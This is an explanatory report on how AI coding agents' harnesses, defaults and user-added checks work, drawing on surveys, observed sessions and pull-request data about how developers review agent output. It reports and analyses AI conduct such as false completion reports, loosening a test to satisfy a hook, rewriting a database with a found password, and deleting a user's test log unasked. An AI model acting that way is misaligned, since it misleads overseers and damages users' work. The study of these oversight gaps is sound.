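# What users' own checks on AI coding and research assistants reveal about gaps in the tools' defaults

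## What does an AI assistant check by default, and what do users add?

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes and changes software based on a user's description of a task in ordinary language. It searches the project's files, edits them, runs commands on the computer and reports what it did. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, GitHub Copilot and Cursor all work roughly this way. AI research assistants search the web or a library, read what they find and write an answer with citations.

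AI coding and research assistants sometimes present wrong or unfinished work as finished. Users have responded by adding their own checks, such as written instructions, automatic tests, second reviewers and restricted permissions. A check that many users had to add may point to something the tool should have done by default, or it may only reflect the needs of particular projects. Telling these apart requires knowing what the tools do before anyone configures them, and the evidence on that is much richer for coding assistants than for research assistants.

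### Model, agent and harness

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so to fix a bug it needs other software to open files and run commands. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding tools and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything around the model. It runs the working loop, supplies tools and context, and controls permissions. The smallest harness in the comparison has about 100 lines of code and the largest about a million.

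*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness first assembles a prompt from the vendor's instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permissions, any instruction files the user has written, and the request itself. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a command to run, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model outputs a message to the user, the turn ends.

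Under that stopping rule, the basic loop ends when the model writes something like "I fixed the bug", whether or not any test has run. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code likewise says that Claude stops when the work "looks done", and that without a check Claude can run, the user becomes "the verification loop".

### Where a default comes from

A default is what the tool does when the user has configured nothing. It can come from four places.

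Training is one source of an assistant's default checks. When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, it ran on a model named codex-1. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) explains that codex-1 was trained on real coding tasks with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, and could run tests repeatedly until they passed. Because a habit like this is part of the model, it can appear even when the model isn't instructed to do it.

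The system prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor sends with every request, also shapes what an agent checks by default. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) lists among its functions guidance on when to read files, run tests and conclude a task. One example is OpenAI's Codex prompt for GPT-5.1, an older model, copied in Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md*. In modes where the agent never asks for approval, it may run tests on its own initiative. In interactive modes, it should wait until the user is ready to finalise, because tests "take time to run and slow down iteration", unless the task is itself about tests. OpenAI deliberately wrote the prompt so that the same model could test its work in one mode and only offer to test it in another.

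Another layer is harness logic, which is code that runs regardless of what the model produces. Claude Code, for example, saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit. In one pair of runs on the same bug in *Self-Harness* (2026), the original harness let the agent stop after a syntax check, and all four tests for the bug failed, as did five tests of other behaviour. A revised harness had the agent repair missing dependencies and run the tests before submitting, and all 72 passed. A single pair of runs shows that the harness can determine whether the agent runs tests, but not how often it makes that difference.

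The fourth source is product settings, which vendors ship with default values. OpenAI divides Codex's settings into a sandbox mode, which determines what the agent is technically able to do, and an approval policy, which determines when it must ask first. Claude Code has a comparable range of permission modes, and Anthropic has changed the default between versions.

A user who watches an agent skip the tests cannot tell which of the four is responsible, even by reading the system prompt. *Arbiter* (2026) counted 1,490 lines in Claude Code's prompt, 298 in Codex's and 245 in Gemini CLI's, and attributes the spread to different choices about what belongs in the prompt and what belongs in tool definitions, training or runtime logic. A check missing from the prompt may therefore exist somewhere else. It may also move. Barbaste and colleagues found that between April and July 2026, several harnesses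 shifted rules about behaviour from prompt text into configuration.

### A bug fix with nothing configured

Suppose an online shop misreads dates. A customer types 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and the shop books a delivery for 4 March. A developer asks an unconfigured coding agent to fix the bug.

The agent searches the project for code that handles dates, opens the right file and finds a function that reads the month first. It changes the function to read the day first. What it does next is less predictable. It may run the project's whole test suite, try a single date in a short script, or do neither and say it has fixed the bug.

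In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) roughly measured how often agents check their work as they go. They ran seven coding models, none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, on standard programming benchmarks. Only 6.2 to 13.6 per cent of the turns in which an agent edited something were followed by a recognisable checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. An agent can score low on this measure and still test its final result. For example, one that edits in five successive turns and then tests once scores 20 per cent. The figures do show, however, that changes usually accumulate unchecked for a while.

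In the shop, the same function also reads delivery files from an American supplier, which put the month first, so the fix stops it from reading them correctly. An existing test for the supplier files would fail if somebody ran it. An agent that tried only one customer date would see the right answer and report success. This is a false completion report, a statement that the task is done when part of the result is broken, and it can happen without any intent to mislead.

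In a worse case, the agent might notice that old orders carry wrong dates and correct those too, using a database password it found in the developer's environment. Claude Code's saved copies would not help. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that they cover changes to files and can't undo actions on databases and other remote systems.

### The same fix with a user's checks

The developer might then add a verification workflow, a set of checks that the assistant's output and actions must pass before anyone relies on them.

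The easiest addition is a context file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads into the model's context at each session. The developer writes one line stating that supplier files use American dates and another requiring the agent to run the full test suite before it reports. These lines prevent the mistake if the model follows them, but it may overlook them in a long session, and the file cannot enforce them.

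The developer can also ask for a plan first. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes but does not edit the source. The plan would include changing a shared function and correcting stored orders, and a developer who remembers the supplier would object to both. But Anthropic advises skipping the plan when one sentence could describe the change, and this fix looks that simple to anyone who doesn't know about the supplier.

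A hook, by contrast, is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop, whatever the model decides. The developer sets one to run the test suite whenever the agent tries to finish. When the supplier test fails, the harness returns the failure to the agent, which has to keep working. The hook now acts as a gate, meaning a check outside the model that blocks a step until some condition holds. However, Claude Code ends the turn anyway after eight consecutive blocks, and a test suite only detects errors that somebody wrote a test for. An agent that loosened the supplier test until it passed would also satisfy the hook.

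A second reviewer, meaning a separate run of a model with a fresh context, could catch that. It is given the requirement and the diff, the line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes, but not the reasoning that led the first agent to its answer. A weakened test stands out in a diff. However, Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

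Finally, the developer can give the agent a database account that can read orders but not change them. The database will then reject the agent's attempt to rewrite old orders, whatever reasoning led to it, though the date bug will remain.

People check a coding agent's work through code review, where they examine changes it has already made, and action approval, where they decide whether it may do something, such as run a command or read a secret, before it does it. A developer who is careful about one can still be careless about the other.

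### Advice and enforcement

*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight mechanisms by which a project can configure an agent, based on the documentation of five coding tools. The paper groups the mechanisms by what they contain. The last column of the table groups them by whether they advise the model or constrain it, because that distinction is more useful for checking.

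| Mechanism | What it is | Advises or constrains? |
|---|---|---|
| Context files | Project information that the harness loads at every session | Advises |
| Rules | Standing instructions, sometimes only for certain files | Advises, at least in Claude Code |
| Skills | Reusable procedures that load when needed, occasionally with scripts | Advises |
| Commands | Shortcuts with which the user sends a stored prompt | Advises |
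| Subagents | Helper agents with their own context and tools | Advises through its prompt; constrains through its tool list |
| Settings | Configuration of the tool itself, including permissions | Constrains where it denies an action |
| Hooks | Scripts at fixed points of the loop | Constrains where it blocks an action |
| External tool connections | Links to databases and services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Extends what the agent can do; limits depend on the service |

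In February 2026, Galster and colleagues found that no tool offered all eight. Claude Code lacked only rules, which Anthropic has since added. Most of the projects they studied relied on context files, which amount to advice.

Anthropic's memory documentation describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) advises against putting a line such as "never do this" there. The model will follow it most of the time, but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file the agent reads. Anthropic recommends hooks and permissions for anything that absolutely must not happen.

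Users can also remove default instructions by accident. Claude Code's built-in instructions include running tests before declaring work complete. According to the same guide, installing a custom output style, perhaps just to change the tone of the answers, removes those instructions unless a particular setting keeps them.

Enforced checks also have limits. Some of Claude Code's hooks leave the decision to another model, so the harness guarantees that the check runs but not that the verdict is right. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. In the shop, an agent that reached the orders through an MCP server would be outside the sandbox, though the read-only account would still stop it from changing them.

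### The parallel for research assistants

By default, a research assistant typically returns prose with links. A link does not establish that the source exists as described or that it supports the sentence before the link, so users open each source, find the passage and compare it with the claim. OpenAI's published instructions for codex-1 set a similar requirement for coding. The agent had to cite file lines and terminal output, and make sure that each citation was directly relevant to the text before it. A coding agent can also run a test that passes or fails, but most claims in a literature review have no equivalent, so a person must do much of the checking by reading.

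### Gaps and preferences

A missing check is a gap in defaults when users need it for ordinary work and the unconfigured tool omits it or performs it unreliably. A check is a preference when only the project could have supplied it. Two-space indentation is a preference, since plenty of good software uses four. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* gives another example, a rule to reject any database change that drops a column without first filling in replacement data. The rule is sensible, but no vendor could know that a given team wants it.

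*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a case that looks much more like a gap. The researchers gave agents 60 programming tasks that required third-party packages but named none, and recorded which versions the agents chose. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs, or 29 per cent. For GitHub Actions, a service that automates project chores, it did so in all 30 runs, relying on memory when a lookup would have found the newer release. The researchers then installed a hook that compared each version with the public registry and blocked outdated ones. In a second set of runs, with the hook in place, the agents again wrote outdated versions 42 times, but ended on the latest release in 39 of those cases.

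Even here, "always use the newest version" is partly a preference, because some of the outdated choices were deliberate, for compatibility with other software, and some teams wait several days before adopting any new release. But an assistant should look up which versions exist before choosing one, whatever the team prefers, and a vendor can see that without knowing the project.

Testing also has a general part and a project-specific part. Nearly everyone whose project has a test suite wants the agent to run it before reporting success, but the command differs from project to project. A line in a context file such as "run npm test before committing" therefore supplies a local fact and may also fill a gap in the tool's defaults. Anthropic's advice on when to add a line to CLAUDE.md covers both purposes. It suggests adding one when the model makes the same mistake a second time, which may indicate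 a weakness in the tool, and also when a new teammate would need the same information, which indicates that the line is about the project.

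## How carefully do developers check what coding agents produce and do?

Most developers who use coding agents check the code they get back, usually by reading it. They are less careful about what the agent does along the way, such as which commands it runs and which files it opens. The evidence comes from surveys, observed working sessions, records of code changes and vendors' usage data. The surveys are the best evidence of which checks people have adopted, while the usage data and one experiment are better evidence of how much attention those checks get.

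### What developers report doing

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed coding agent users in August and September 2026. Posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, brought in 492 submissions. To reach developers outside North America, the researchers also used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and received another 91 submissions.

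Respondents could earn six dollars, and the researchers found only 203 of the 583 submissions usable. They first removed 122 that were incomplete or duplicated, failed an attention check or had another basic fault. Five of those respondents had identified themselves as bots or language models. The survey was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, but completion times in the LinkedIn group formed two clusters that met at about 13 minutes, so the researchers dropped the 251 faster responses. They then examined 38 suspicious cases by hand and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

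The time limit probably excluded some honest people who work quickly, and some AI-written answers may have remained. But the main results pointed the same way in both recruitment groups, including the Prolific group, from which the time limit removed nobody. The respondents are not a random sample of developers. About 64 per cent lived in the United States, half used agents daily and 79 per cent used Claude Code.

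| Check | Share of respondents who reported it |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Require approval or a warning before risky actions | 63% |
| Inspect diffs | 56% |
| Work out the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Require extra human review for high-risk changes | 50% |
| Rely on automated tests, including those that run on every proposed change | 38% |
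| Have another developer review the code | 21% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |
| Have another AI tool review the code | 12% |

Most of the common checks require a person to read something and judge it. Far fewer people rely on tests, which can run unattended, than on diffs. The 38 per cent figure counts people who rely on tests when they review, so it may leave out some whose agents run tests anyway.

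The respondents had reasons to check agents' work. 41 per cent said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39 per cent said they often got output that was plausible but incorrect. But 51 per cent found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents generated. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

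Supervising agents is also tiring. Agents had reduced the workload of 83 per cent of respondents, yet 63 per cent rated at least half of the survey's ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked survey respondents how often they approved seven types of agent action without looking closely. Sixty-four per cent often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services.

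In the survey, respondents who carefully reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely as the others to approve its actions without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67 per cent of the others. A gap that small could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to show that the two habits are unrelated. The result is compatible with careful reviewers having less than half the odds of the others, or odds about 40 per cent higher.

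A coding agent may take actions that don't appear in the diff. In the online shop, a reviewer could read every line of the date fix and not learn that the agent had also rewritten old orders.

Inspecting diffs was the one partial exception. Developers who did so were less likely to approve four types of action: reading secrets, accessing personal or proprietary data, changing production settings and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. I would put limited weight on this finding, because only six of the 76 links they tested between review practices and approvals were significant, and one of those was in the opposite direction.

 

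Developers who knew about the risks were more likely to approve agents' actions without close review. Of the 201 respondents who answered, 147 knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code with passwords written into it. Among them, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, against 43 per cent of the 46 who reported knowing of none. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds were still 2.8 times as high among those who knew of a problem. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

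Learning about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, and the adjustment may not fully account for that. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that users skip this check because they haven't heard about the danger.

Approving an action without a close look can be reasonable, for example when a developer has seen the same test command fifty times or runs the agent in an isolated environment. But the survey showed no sign that developers made up for looser supervision with safeguards like isolation. Those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more without looking, and none of 110 comparisons between autonomy and the use of safeguards was significant.

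The survey's timing also makes the result harder to interpret. Anthropic began replacing manual approval as Claude Code's default on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, when the survey was probably under way or about to start. The survey did not ask about lists of pre-approved commands, so some respondents' answers may reflect their settings more than how closely they pay attention.

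### How much freedom developers give their agents

Wu and colleagues also asked respondents how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53 per cent chose 4 or 5, compared with 34 per cent for planning. Yet 12 per cent supervised testing closely, and 13 per cent let agents plan independently.

In a statistical model of these ratings, differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation, and average differences between activities for only 2.1 per cent. Who is using the agent is therefore a much better predictor of its autonomy than the type of work, such as documentation or security.

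The remaining 70.3 per cent includes measurement error and any adjustments that individual developers make from one activity to the next. Developers may well supervise some tasks more closely than others, but they don't agree on which ones, so it is hard for a vendor to choose one level of autonomy that suits everybody.

Developers agreed more on when an agent should stop and ask. About 65 per cent wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent when instructions were ambiguous. They said they had stepped in mostly because of misunderstandings, where the agent had got the task wrong (65 per cent), picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent had stepped in over a risky or destructive command. Permission prompts do little about the more common problems,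 because an agent that has misunderstood the task may run only harmless commands.

When the researchers asked what would make people give agents more autonomy, 66 per cent of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability. But 59 per cent mentioned at least one of three other things: limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions.

### What researchers saw when they watched

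Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) also watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers had chosen. "Vibe coding" means accepting generated code without reading it carefully.

Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made, all while working within their own area of expertise. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code. They watched its decisions and tried out the program, and two of them refused to let it install certain packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly to explain the existing system.

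The sample is so small that this is only suggestive, but it makes sense that developers read code when they know enough to judge it and otherwise check whether the program works. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a woman without formal training in software engineering used an agent to build a healthcare platform that she could not have built alone. She could not realistically check it by reading all the code.

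The observed developers also kept control by giving agents only a few steps at a time. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Small steps make each check easier, but a survey question about reviewing code would not capture this practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work, using a changing set of improvised practices.

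Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, who reported modifying the agent's code about half the time on average. In open-ended answers, 23 said agents were unsuited to producing code that needs no changes or verification, while five said they were suited to it. The researchers had emailed 4,141 people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and 6 per cent responded. Respondents probably liked AI tools more than most, which makes their insistence on checking more striking, but they may also know more about how to check than a typical user.

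In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 unresolved issues in projects the developers had already contributed to. For 84 per cent of the 269 prompts they sent, the developers followed the agent's work live instead of doing something else.

For 23 per cent of prompts, developers' only check was to watch the agent, and they read neither the diff nor the agent's explanation. Only half of the prompts asked for code changes, so this figure is not the share of code that went in unread. When the agent changed code, developers read the diff 67 per cent of the time and the explanation 31 per cent of the time. They also ran tests or examined logs themselves in 21 of the 33 issues, so changes in an unread diff might still have been tested later.

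Reading diffs can miss the side effects of an agent's commands, as two incidents in these sessions show. One developer was studying a test log when the agent, without being asked, ran new tests that deleted it. Another had to abandon an issue after a long series of the agent's commands corrupted the working environment.

The sessions took place in early 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much weaker model than those now available. Only three of the developers had used Cursor before, and newcomers with a researcher watching probably check more than they would alone after a year of daily use.

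### What pull requests record

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, submitted for review before it is merged. Public projects record who commented on or approved each one, so researchers can study far more cases than they could observe directly.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,000 GitHub projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people. They retrieved the histories of 2,860 of these projects, which included more than 2.5 million pull requests up to February 2026. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12 per cent, slightly below the rate for pull requests written by people, which stayed at about 14 per cent.

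This looks like growing caution, though a minority of projects account for most of the change. In the median project, the share of agent changes merged without review was close to zero in every month. Projects that did merge agent changes unreviewed seemed to choose which ones, skipping review for 69 per cent of changes to tests but only 25 per cent of bug fixes. Skipping review of tests is understandable but risky, because a weakened test can hide bugs in any of the code it covers.

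It is harder to tell whether the reviews were independent. The next table averages the shares across projects over the whole period, weighting each project equally, so its figures for unreviewed changes are higher than those for February 2026.

| Who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
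| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent pull requests get less independent review than human ones depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool and the developer who invoked it is the author, somebody other than the author took part in 25.4 per cent of agent pull requests, compared with 48 per cent of human ones, and independent review has fallen sharply. If the agent is the author, that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the share for agent pull requests rises to 65.5 per cent, which is higher than for human ones. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible, and the conflicting results were one reason they went on to develop a theory of code review.

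The first definition seems more useful for judging whether a check is adequate, because the person who wrote the request may share the agent's misunderstanding or may have left out a fact the agent needed. In the online shop, a developer who had forgotten about the American supplier would probably also miss the mistake in the diff.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found what looks like the opposite trend. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects declined.

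Reviewers may have approved more and commented less because they got used to agents and stopped looking as hard, or because the agents improved, in which case the change would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But they had no direct measure of code quality, and the effects of experience and date are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience as time passes.

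The two studies are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a change got any human review, and Yu and colleagues measured what people did during reviews. Projects could be reviewing more agent changes while giving each one less attention. The reviews Yu and colleagues studied also date from roughly the first seven months of 2025, before most of the fall in unreviewed changes.

Both studies rely on GitHub records, which don't show whether a developer read the whole diff before opening the pull request. The studies also count anyone who clicks "approve" as a reviewer, even if they didn't read the changes.

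### What happens at the approval prompt

Developers commonly say that they keep agents under control. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 59 per cent used agents at work. About 63 per cent rarely or never let agents run fully on autopilot, and 60 per cent blocked them from making system changes without approval. An earlier survey, in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), found a similar reluctance to depend on AI when learning, with only 1 per cent using AI alone and 58 per cent combining it with technical documentation.

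These surveys probably overrepresent people who use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) makes the same point about the site's larger annual survey, whose respondents volunteer and mostly hear about it through the site. But the 60 per cent is close to the 63 per cent of respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey who required approval or warnings before risky actions.

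Requiring approval only helps if somebody considers the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

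A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 per cent of commands if 99 per cent were harmless. Carelessness would show in how people respond to the rare dangerous command, which Anthropic tested in an experiment.

One study hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people no longer reading the prompts after a long run of harmless requests.

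The experiment may overstate the problem. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, people would have to be several times more careful with their own code for manual approval to catch even half of such commands.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. Full automatic approval rose from about 20 per cent among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions to over 40 per cent among those with 750 or more, but the interruption rate also rose, from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Experienced users may be watching for signs of trouble instead of approving each step. That would fit the survey by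 Wu and colleagues, in which 57 per cent of respondents watched the output and intervened when necessary.

The increase may have causes other than growing trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people changing a setting they had never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Even when someone is watching, a destructive command can finish before they interrupt it.

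### Why stated and observed checking differ

Some of the apparent conflict arises because surveys count people who have a habit, while usage data count individual decisions. A developer who requires approval for risky commands and then approves nearly all of them fits both the 63 per cent and the 97 per cent figures. Similarly, someone who reads two diffs out of three can truthfully say "I inspect diffs".

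Developers may also overestimate how carefully they check. Respondents tend to give answers that reflect well on them, and it is hard to notice when reading has turned into skimming. Observing developers avoids relying on their memory, but people who know a researcher is watching have a reason to be thorough.

The amount of code can also make careful review impossible, even for developers who believe in it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they adopted agents. Reading 15,000 lines as closely as 300 takes fifty times as long.

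For these reasons, the surveys are better evidence of which checks users think they need than of how well users perform them. The clearest example is the approval prompt, which Claude Code included by default for a long time and which users mostly clicked through or turned off. A built-in check can therefore still leave a gap if it depends on attention that people don't give it.

Users give some things more attention than others. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. The rates are not directly comparable, because plans offer more to disagree with. But a plan also describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, whereas users often have to decipher a shell command. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that users now verify agents' work in tedious, manual ways, and that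 neither diffs nor unit tests suit everyone who has to do it. It argues that tools should instead fit the evidence to the task and the user, for example by displaying a finished web page or summarising how a data pipeline handled missing values.

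## What do developers tell their agents in writing, and do the agents comply?

Developers who want to change how an agent works often start with a context file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Public projects store these files with their code, so researchers can read thousands of them to see which checks developers ask for. In the largest recent sample of popular projects, about half of those with such files require the agent to verify its work before calling it done. Agents are far more likely to do something when a written rule requires it, but they don't comply reliably. Experiments have found that written rules have little effect on whether agents solve the task.

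### How many projects have instruction files

Adoption estimates depend on which projects researchers count. Galster and colleagues searched 32,564 established projects on GitHub and found configuration for an AI coding tool in 2,853 of them, or just under 9 per cent. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and recently active projects in October 2026 and found a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file in 26.3 per cent of them, and in 59.6 per cent of the 89 projects with the most stars. Zarzycki's count is more recent and covers more popular projects, which probably explains much of the difference.

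Most projects that configure an agent use only a context file. Galster and colleagues found context files in at least 61.5 per cent of the repositories using each tool. Cursor's rules and Gemini's settings were also common, but none of the other mechanisms, such as hooks and subagents, appeared in more than 20 per cent of the repositories for Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor or Gemini.

These counts include only files that a project shares through its repository. Developers can also keep hooks and permission rules in personal settings, where researchers can't see them. Nearly half of the active command-line users in Anthropic's data had pre-approved some shell commands, yet fewer than a fifth of the Claude Code repositories that Galster and colleagues found contained a settings file. The two figures describe different people at different times, but they suggest that much of the configuration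 is private. Repository data are therefore weak evidence of how many developers enforce anything, though they are good evidence of what teams write down for everyone.

### What the files contain

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 context files for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot and labelled more than 300 of them by hand. Testing appeared in 75.9 per cent, implementation details in 70.8 per cent and system architecture in 68.1 per cent. Only 14.8 per cent covered security, and only 14.5 per cent covered performance.

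A file that covers testing may only give the project's test command, or it may also require the agent to run the tests. Zarzycki's census helps to separate the two because it used language models to split the files into 341,852 statements and classify each one. In an average project, 53 per cent were rules, 30 per cent were descriptions and 18 per cent were references such as commands.

Among projects with instruction files, 49.7 per cent had a rule about verifying work before declaring it done. This was the most common specific subject, but writing tests (48.2 per cent) and maintaining the instruction files (44.3 per cent) were close enough that the order could be due to chance.

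A rule telling the agent to verify its work before finishing requires little knowledge of a particular project, so a vendor could make it a default, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. Developers may repeat the rule because the default fails too often. They may also have written it as a precaution, or accepted it from a generator or template, without seeing an agent skip verification. The instruction files rarely show which. Zarzycki found that 74 per cent of directives had no stated reason, and only 10.8 per cent of projects cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions.

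More specific protections are much less common. Of the files with rules on writing tests, 4.9 per cent prohibit weakening a test to make it pass, and 8.1 per cent prohibit trivial tests. Of those with rules on describing pull requests, 27.2 per cent require a test plan or other evidence of verification. In the online shop, a typical context file might require the agent to run the supplier test but would probably not forbid loosening it.

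These percentages depend on how the models classified the text. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' answers, and the models matched those subject-area labels only 43 to 50 per cent of the time. The models agreed with each other much more often, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The 49.7 per cent figure is best read as "roughly half", and the small percentages are even less certain.

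Security content is also scarce in older files. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) read a random sample of 65 Cursor rule files for *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* and found less about security than about code quality, project structure or maintainability. Developers may be handling security elsewhere. About half of the respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues restricted what agents could access, and most such restrictions wouldn't appear in a context file.

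### Why developers change their rules

Developers of popular projects keep working on their instruction files. Zarzycki found that 81.8 per cent of projects with instruction files had edited them after creating them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that edits came in short bursts and mostly added small amounts of text.

Sun and colleagues found nearly the reverse in 12,110 older Cursor rule files, 67.3 per cent of which never changed. But most of those files came from small projects, and a file in a short project has little time to need an update. A single person maintained 68.5 per cent of the repositories, and the median repository had only 29 commits (saved sets of changes).

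Researchers disagree more about what prompts the edits. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects that used Cursor or one of four similar editors, and surveyed 99 practitioners. Of those surveyed, 77.78 per cent said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a new prohibition. But across 1,540 rule changes in the projects' histories, the leading reasons were adding context (29.35 per cent) and enriching what was already there (26.22 per cent).

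Again, the sources conflict partly because one counts people and the other counts individual events. Someone who adds project context every week and corrects an agent's mistake once a month is included in the 77.78 per cent, even though most of their edits add context.

A project's history also records what changed more reliably than why. If the developer at the online shop adds "supplier files use American dates" after the agent breaks the delivery import, a researcher reading the change sees a new piece of context but not the error that prompted it. Cai and colleagues examined commit messages and the other files in each commit, but developers often leave the triggering incident out of both.

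The survey is probably biased in the other direction, because people remember an agent's mistake more easily than a routine update. The respondents also may not have written the rules in the 83 projects. Errors are a common motive for changing rules, but neither source can establish what share of rules began with an error.

Even a rule that began with an error does not necessarily reveal a gap in the defaults, since no vendor could have known about the shop's American supplier. The same correction appearing in many projects with little in common would be stronger evidence of one.

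The survey and the files also differ on priorities. Practitioners rated architectural constraints, such as which parts of a program may depend on which, as highly important, but the files consisted mostly of lower-level rules on workflow and formatting. Formatting rules are easy to state in a line, but a team may never have agreed on its architecture precisely enough to write it down.

### Do the files match the code?

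Accumulated instructions can become false as the project changes. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked the instruction files of 3,346 projects against their code. They tested 41,090 claims about where files and folders are and estimated that 2.2 per cent were wrong, compared with 3.5 per cent in the same projects' READMEs, the introductory documents meant for people. When moving code made claims outdated, developers eventually fixed 61 per cent of them, mostly in the same commit as the move.

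Rules about dependencies fared worse. Existing code broke 33 of 184 such rules (18 per cent) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Ghimire and Damian think these rules often describe the architecture a team wants instead of the one it has. An agent that reads such a rule gets contradictory guidance, because the file forbids a pattern that the surrounding code uses.

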